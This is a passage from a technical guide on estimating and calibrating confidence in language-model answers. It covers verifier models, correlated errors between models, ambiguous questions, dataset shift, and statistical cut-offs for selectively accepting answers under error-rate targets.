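1. Collect ten replies from the first model at a temperature of 1 and calculate their degree uncertainty, with the probability of entailment as the similarity. This is the self-distance.
2. Accept the answer if the self-distance is below a lower threshold, and reject it if the self-distance is above an upper one.
3. For the remaining questions, collect ten replies from the verifier and calculate the average distance between the two models' replies in the same way. This is the cross-distance.
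4. Accept the answer if the cross-distance is below a third threshold.

In one example, Llama 3 70B was asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Nine of its ten replies were Elkie Brooks, and one was Chris Rea, the right answer. The self-distance was only 0.183. All ten replies from Mixtral, the verifier, were Chris Rea, and the cross-distance was 0.922.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on three question-answering datasets, using 400 labelled questions to set the thresholds. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the AUROC averaged over the other models rose by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. They had to call the verifier on 40% to 49% of the questions to get 70% of this gain, and on 72% to 87% to get 95% of it, so the reduction in calls is modest for a user who wants nearly the full gain.

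They estimate the extra computation, relative to checking the first model alone, as pNᵥ/Nₜ, where p is the share of questions sent to the verifier, and Nᵥ and Nₜ are the parameter counts of the verifier and the first model. Sending half the questions from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter verifier adds five times the original computation. An API user would use prices instead of parameter counts. Sending half of 10,000 questions adds 50,000 requests.

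The two-stage procedure has a serious gap. If all ten replies had named Elkie Brooks, the self-distance would have been close to 0, and step 2 would have accepted the answer without calling the verifier. Xue and colleagues also tested a version that avoids this by calling the verifier every time and scoring each question as

(1 − λ) × self-distance + λ × cross-distance

With λ = 0.5, a unanimous answer that the verifier always contradicts scores about 0.5, and one that it always confirms scores about 0.

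A cheaper option is to ask the verifier once about each unanimous answer. In the earlier example, the 120 unanimous answers all had a confidence of 0.88. Suppose the verifier repeats 3 of the 14 wrong answers and disagrees with 10 of the 106 right ones. The two models then agree on 99 answers, of which 97% are right, and disagree on 21, of which 48% are right.

Someone who can run an open model can also pass the answers through it and train a classifier on its hidden states. Tan and colleagues did this with several models for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, using only the text of Qwen's answers. On self-consistent errors, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.874 with Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states and about 0.81 with those of 3-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.825 for a classifier trained on Qwen's own hidden states.

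### When both models make the same mistake

If both models always answer Chicago, the self-distance and cross-distance are both 0, and the check makes the user more confident in a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models agreed on errors more often when they shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate.

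*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

These rates are much higher than Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, partly because a multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers, and one of them is often more plausible than the rest. The 9.6% also counts only errors that the second model repeated every time. Neither kind of result gives the rate for a particular pair of models on a user's own questions.

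A user can measure that rate on labelled questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs each of one model's five replies with each of the other model's five. It divides the number of pairs in which both replies give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one reply is wrong. If one model wrongly answers Chicago five times and the other answers Chicago twice and St. Louis three times, the result for that question is 10/25 = 0.40. For the full measure, the user sums each of the two counts across all questions before dividing.

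A low value doesn't prove that the verifier is useful, since a model that gives random wrong answers would also score low. The user should also check how much the verifier improves the AUROC among unanimous answers. Mistakes that both models share will remain among the answers they agree on, and only outside evidence, such as a document or a reference answer, can expose them.

### Questions with several acceptable answers

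Replies can also disagree when all of them are correct. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. A model should always answer insulin when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, but it can reasonably name several medications when asked which one to take for type 2 diabetes. If two of five replies name metformin, two name sulfonylureas and one names DPP-4 inhibitors, the semantic entropy is 1.05 and metformin's degree confidence is only 0.4, although all three are established treatments.

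Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula applied to the replies alone can tell this situation from ignorance. Let p be the model's distribution over K possible answers and p* the true distribution. They define the model's error as the divergence between the two:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p)

Suppose a model divides its replies equally among three answers. If all three are equally valid, p* equals p and the error is 0. If only one is valid, the error is −ln(1/3) = 1.10. The replies are the same in both cases, so any score calculated from them is too. In general, the least likely of K answers has a probability of at most 1/K, so the error is at least ln K if that answer is the only valid one.

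To test this, they estimated p* for 3,021 ambiguous questions by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For example, a perfect model asked for one component of the fire triangle would answer heat 35% of the time, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. They measured how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's error, using a score interpreted like AUROC. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 to 0.67 on the ambiguous questions.

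A user needs to know whether a particular answer is acceptable, and this definition of error doesn't quite measure that. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but it has a large divergence because it never answers "heat" or "fuel". The near-random scores therefore don't show how well semantic entropy predicts whether an answer is acceptable.

To test that directly, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions for *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). The first question in each set has one right answer, and the second asks for any one of several right answers. The third lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, it might ask which city hosted the Summer Olympics without giving the year. A judge model marked a reply to the third question correct only if it asked for clarification. The table gives the PRR (0 is random and 1 is perfect), averaged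 over GPT-4.1 and four open models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Eccentricity | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All the methods did worse on the second and third sets of questions, but they still beat random rejection. The performance of stated confidence fell the most when several answers were right, though the size of the drop depended on the model. It stayed competitive for GPT-4.1 but fell sharply for Llama 3.3 70B. None of the five models tested was a reasoning model.

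When an ambiguous question has several right answers, the replies vary, so the estimated uncertainty is too high. When the question was incomplete, the models almost never asked for clarification. They often settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so the estimated uncertainty was too low.

Held-out data may hide the first problem completely. If a dataset lists only metformin as correct, it labels the other drugs wrong, and a method that gave them low confidence appears to have worked. To check for this, the user can sort about 200 questions into the three kinds by hand, mark every acceptable answer as right, and compare the accuracy of each kind at the same level of agreement. If answers with an agreement of 0.4 are right 45% of the time on questions with one answer and 90% of the time on questions with several, a single curve can't fit both. The user can then fit separate curves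 or add the kind of question as a feature.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes an automatic check for questions with more than one reading. The check sends a model a request for possible clarifications of the question, and a program groups them by meaning. The check then uses another request to estimate how likely each reading is, and the entropy of these estimates is the ambiguity score. Two equally likely readings would give a score of 0.69. The check wouldn't flag the question about type 2 diabetes, which has several answers but only one reading.

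### Changes after fitting

If a user splits labelled questions at random into a training set and a test set, both sets cover the same subjects in the same style. The test then can't measure how well the method works on other kinds of questions.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested such changes with 19 methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They used 500 labelled questions to choose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of the wrong answers, then applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the gap between the intended and actual share caught, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. Each column uses a different dataset for the 500 labelled questions.

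| Method and model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, Llama | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| Eigenvalue, Llama | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| Eccentricity, Llama | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Stated confidence, Llama | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Degree, GPT-4o mini | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| Eigenvalue, GPT-4o mini | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| Eccentricity, GPT-4o mini | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
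| Stated confidence, GPT-4o mini | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

For the three agreement scores, cut-offs from another set of factual questions worked as well as cut-offs from TriviaQA. Cut-offs from mathematics problems worked much worse for the degree and eigenvalue scores. With a gap of 0.169, a cut-off meant to catch 80% of the errors could catch 63%. A cut-off carries over only if wrong answers have a similar spread of scores on both datasets, and wrong answers to mathematics problems may vary more than wrong names do. Stated confidence was inaccurate even when the dataset stayed the same, probably because models use only a few values and a cut-off can't separate answers with the same value.

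Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding three earlier questions and answers, or a typing error or two, had little effect on most methods. An instruction that began "Be confident in your responses" lowered the performance of many methods, though agreement scores declined less than the others. Developers sometimes put similar instructions in their products' system messages, so the labelled answers should be generated with the product's full prompt.

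A change of dataset can harm a trained estimator more than it harms a single cut-off. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that use a model's hidden states. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best classifiers had a PRR of 0.63 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Its PRR fell to 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets and to 0.26 after training on one other question-answering dataset. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, had a PRR of 0.57. For long answers, the classifier's PRR fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

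These classifiers need internal access, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers built on replies. Pedapati and colleagues transferred theirs between models but not between datasets. Stacey and colleagues also found that design choices with little effect on the original dataset could have a large effect on others. A user who expects questions on new subjects can test how well a classifier transfers by holding out one whole subject at a time, instead of random questions, and comparing the results with those of an untrained score such as degree.

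Sometimes only the overall accuracy changes, and the correction is then simple. Suppose accuracy falls from 68% to 40%, while right answers and wrong answers each keep the same spread of agreement scores. Bayes' rule then moves the log-odds of every answer by the same amount:

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.68/0.32) = −1.16

On the earlier curve, the log-odds for full agreement fall from 2 to 0.84, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.70. The user can make this correction by refitting the intercept on a small set of new labels. If the scores have also become less informative, the user has to refit the whole curve.

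Updating a model can change both its accuracy and how much its replies vary. After each update, the user can rerun the original labelled questions, grade the answers against the same references, and check whether accuracy at each level of agreement has changed. This doesn't detect a change in what people ask, because detecting that requires labels for recent questions. Suppose the average confidence of 100 randomly chosen recent answers is 0.80, but only 68 are right. If the estimates were still calibrated, the number right would have a standard deviation of at most 4, so a shortfall of 12 is very unlikely to be chance.

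Between these checks, the user can track the share of unanimous answers and the average reply length without labels. A sudden change in either is a reason to label a new sample early. Stable figures are weaker evidence that the estimates still hold, because a model can be wrong about a new subject and still repeat its answers just as consistently.

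## Choosing which answers to accept

A user who has a confidence for every answer still has to decide which answers to use and which to withhold or check. Researchers call this selective question answering. The user can set the confidence cut-off based on how serious a mistake would be, how many answers they have time to check, or the highest error rate they will tolerate.

### When a wrong answer has a price

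Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 9, and withholding the answer is worth 0. If an answer has probability c of being right, accepting it has an expected value of

c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9

This is positive only if c is above 0.9. If the penalty for a wrong answer is w, the cut-off for c is w/(1 + w). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the same rule in test instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a cut-off of t. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a cut-off of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

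If withholding an answer has a value v, the cut-off becomes (w + v)/(w + 1). With w = 9, the cut-off is 0.9 when v is 0. If an expert can supply the right answer at a cost of 0.4, v is 0.6 and the cut-off rises to 0.96. If leaving a question unanswered causes a loss of 0.5, v is −0.5 and the cut-off falls to 0.85.

The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. In the earlier example of 300 labelled answers, 120 had full agreement and 106 of those were right. A user who treated agreement as a probability would accept all 120, for a total value of 106 − 9 × 14 = −20. The fitted curve gives these answers a confidence of 0.88, so the rule withholds them. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 9, the cut-off would be 0.75. The user would then accept these 120 answers and the 60 with agreement of 0.8, for a total value of 154 − 3 × 26 = 76.

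To accept the most confident half of the answers, the user needs only a good ranking, since halving every confidence would select the same 150. Here the user would accept the 120 unanimous answers but need a second score to choose 30 of the next 60, which are tied.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and let them decide when to abstain. The models almost never did, even at the highest penalties. Applying the w/(1 + w) rule to the models' stated confidence, outside the model, raised the average score of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. But every average was still below zero, so withholding every answer would have been better. The stated confidence was too high for the rule to work. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a mean confidence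 of 0.888 and an ECE of 0.499.

### Keeping the error rate below a target

Some users can't quantify the harm of a mistake but can set a target, such as at most 5% of accepted answers being wrong. The score then needn't be a probability, because the user can choose a cut-off and directly measure the error rate among answers accepted at that cut-off, on labelled answers that weren't used to fit the score.

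Suppose a cut-off accepts 200 of these held-out answers and 6 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the true rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing six or fewer errors. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit with the Clopper–Pearson formula. For e errors among m accepted answers, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and m − e. In this example the limit is 5.8%, so the cut-off fails a 5% target, though it would have passed with four errors.

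Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but looser limit, the observed rate plus √(ln 20 / 2m). In the example this is 3% + 8.7% = 11.7%, so a user who uses it must withhold more answers.

### Trying several cut-offs

The 95% applies to one cut-off chosen in advance. Suppose a user tries 20 cut-offs whose true error rates are all just above the target. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. In practice, the cut-offs share many accepted answers, which lowers this figure, but it can still be well above 5%.

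The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs, which the user must list before looking at the labels. With 20 cut-offs, each gets 0.25%. The upper limit for 6 errors in 200 then rises to about 8%. A cut-off that accepts 200 answers passes a 5% target only if at most two of them are wrong.

A user with more labels can avoid the correction by choosing the cut-off on one set of answers and testing only that cut-off on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for each approach.

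A third approach tests the cut-offs in order from strictest to most lenient, each at the full 5% significance level, and stops at the first failure. The first cut-off can pass only if it accepts enough answers. For a target error rate of 5%, even 58 accepted answers with no errors are too few. Taken literally, COIN's formula requires every stricter cut-off to pass, including any that accepts a single answer, so a cut-off can be chosen only if many answers tie for the lowest uncertainty.

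In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 23 acceptance rules on mathematics answers, with a target error rate of 0.5%. Without a correction, in each of the 15 splits of the data they found a rule that seemed to meet the target, but the chosen rules exceeded it on the test answers. With the Bonferroni correction, they found a rule in only five splits, and none of those rules exceeded the target.

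### A less cautious method

Upper limits make a user withhold many right answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, August 2026) proposes a method that accepts more answers but has a weaker guarantee. The method first sorts the labelled answers from most to least reliable and keeps a running total. With a target error rate of 15%, each wrong answer adds 0.85 and each right one subtracts 0.15. The total is zero or below exactly when at most 15% of the answers so far are wrong. For 100 answers with 14 errors, the total is 14 × 0.85 − 86 × 0.15 = −1.

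This constraint comes from *LEC* (2025). Lin and Dong add two safeguards. The total must be at least about 0.85 below zero, as if there had been one more error, and this must also hold at every stricter cut-off. The method then picks the most lenient cut-off that qualifies.

As printed, the second safeguard has the same flaw as COIN's formula. The most reliable answer can bring the total only to −0.15, so no cut-off can qualify unless at least six answers tie for first place. In the experiments, the check presumably started further down the list.

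The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future questions are drawn independently from the same source, and that the share of accepted answers doesn't shrink to zero. It is asymptotic, meaning that the average error rate among accepted answers is at most the target in the limit of infinitely many labels, but the guarantee doesn't bound that rate for any particular number of labels.

Lin and Dong tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CoQA and on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The MedMCQA scores use the probability of each option, which a user with query access can't see. The table gives averages over the two models and 100 random splits, with a target of 15%. The implied error rates with no answers withheld are about 30% on CoQA and 40% on MedMCQA.

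| Rule | CoQA, error rate | CoQA, answered | CoQA, splits above 15% | MedMCQA, error rate | MedMCQA, answered | MedMCQA, splits above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most certain half | 16.2% | 50.0% | 73.5% | 18.3% | 50.0% | 90.5% |
| Observed rate at most 15% | 16.4% | 58.6% | 64.0% | 16.7% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| LEC | 14.8% | 49.5% | 25.5% | 14.6% | 62.0% | 19.0% |
| Lin and Dong | 14.3% | 46.2% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% | 8.0% |
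| Clopper–Pearson limit | 12.4% | 39.1% | 2.5% | 11.8% | 51.4% | 1.5% |

The new method answers about 7 more questions per hundred than one using the Clopper–Pearson limit, but it misses the target more often. The results also depend on the number of labels. On CoQA with only 100 labelled answers, the method answered 30.8% of the questions and exceeded the target in 26% of the splits.

The MedMCQA figures are inconsistent. Accepting the most certain half of the answers produces 9.1 wrong answers per 100 questions (18.3% of 50). Lin and Dong's method accepts 58.7 answers per 100 questions, and 8.1 of them are wrong. Both rules use the same scores, so the larger group should contain nearly all of the smaller one and have at least about as many errors. Variation between splits is unlikely to explain the difference, so these results are weak evidence for the size of the gain.

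### A finite-sample method on free-text answers

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose a cut-off using upper limits on the error rate. Their guarantee holds for any number of labels. With 95% probability over the choice of labelled answers, the true error rate among accepted answers is at most the target. If no cut-off passes, the method reports that the target cannot be met.

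The test used TriviaQA questions and semantic entropy from ten replies. With the Clopper–Pearson limit and a 10% error target, Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.7% of the questions with an error rate of 9.0%, and Qwen2.5 3B answered 51.7% with an error rate of 8.6%. With a 5% target, Llama answered 71.6%. For Qwen, no cut-off passed in 34 of 100 splits, and in the rest it answered 23.8% of the questions on average. With Hoeffding's limit, no cut-off passed for Qwen in any split.

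The guarantee doesn't strictly cover these results. The proof uses the Bonferroni correction, but the published algorithm tests every observed score at the full 5% level and keeps the most lenient one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Dong and Shinnou describe this as testing in a fixed order, but fixed-order testing has to stop at the first failure. The average error rates still stayed below the target in nearly every case.

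### What the guarantees leave out

A 5% error target applies to the accepted answers as a group, so the error rate on a single topic can be much higher. If 900 accepted answers are on easy topics with a 2% error rate and 100 are on a hard topic with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%, which meets the target. A user who cares about the hard topic has to test it separately, using labeled answers from that topic.

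The guarantee also applies only to correctness as defined by the rule used to label the answers. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference passed a threshold of 0.6. Qwen2.5 3B was right on 84% of TriviaQA questions by this rule, whereas the judge in Wang and Zhang's benchmark accepted only 48% of answers from the newer Qwen3-4B. The similarity rule probably counts many wrong names as right. Even a fairly accurate rule can miss errors. For the rule in the earlier audit example, a labelled error rate of 3% means a true rate of about 7%.

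The calculation assumes that the labelled answers are independent. Lee and colleagues had up to five answers to each mathematics problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered samples, five such answers carry about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.45) = 1.8 independent ones. The same issue arises when a user has several questions about each document, and the user can address it by keeping one question per document when testing the cut-off.

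The guarantee lapses if the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes after fitting.

### How many queries to spend

A user can get the model's stated confidence with one request per question and calibrate it using answers labeled as correct or incorrect, but a single request can't show whether the model would answer differently next time.

Sending a second request makes the score much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. Their combined score is the average of the share of replies that give the most common answer and the mean confidence stated in those replies. If two replies agree and state confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The table gives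 AUROCs for stated confidence alone with one request and for the combined score with two or more.

| Subject | 1 request | 2 requests | 5 requests | 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three subjects, two requests with the combined score beat eight requests with either signal alone. Much of the gain in mathematics comes from a set of only 60 competition problems. Without that set, the second request adds 0.08 instead of 0.13. For free-text answers, an NLI model or a judge must also decide whether two replies agree, which may reduce the gain.

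Five requests give a finer measure of agreement and are a reasonable default when mistakes have serious consequences. The user can often stop early. Lee and colleagues draw further replies until a set number agree or disagree with the answer. Stopping once three replies agree or three disagree gives the same verdict as a majority of five. If each reply has an 80% chance of agreeing, this takes about 3.6 replies on average. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gives harder questions more replies and uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy, matching the AUROC of the original method with 59% of its replies. The user has to apply the same stopping rule to the labelled answers, or the cut-off will not be valid for new answers.

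About twenty-five requests are enough to run the full set of reworded prompts in Pedapati and colleagues' classifier, or to get ten replies from the model and ten from a second one, with a few requests left for stated confidence. For GPT-4, the classifier did only slightly better than five stated confidences, so making this many requests for every question is hard to justify. Using a second model is the better option when the main worry is a mistake that the first model repeats every time.

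Extra requests are worthwhile only if they change enough decisions. If accepting a right answer scores 1, accepting a wrong one scores −9, and each request subtracts 0.01, then sending four more requests for each of 10,000 questions subtracts 400 from the total. To make up for this, the extra requests must prevent at least 45 wrong acceptances without losing any right ones. The user can check this on labelled answers by comparing the total score with one request per question and with five. It is usually cheaper to start with one or two requests and send more only for answers near the cut-off, since an answer with a confidence of 0.3 is unlikely to reach a cut-off of 0.9 however many replies the user collects.
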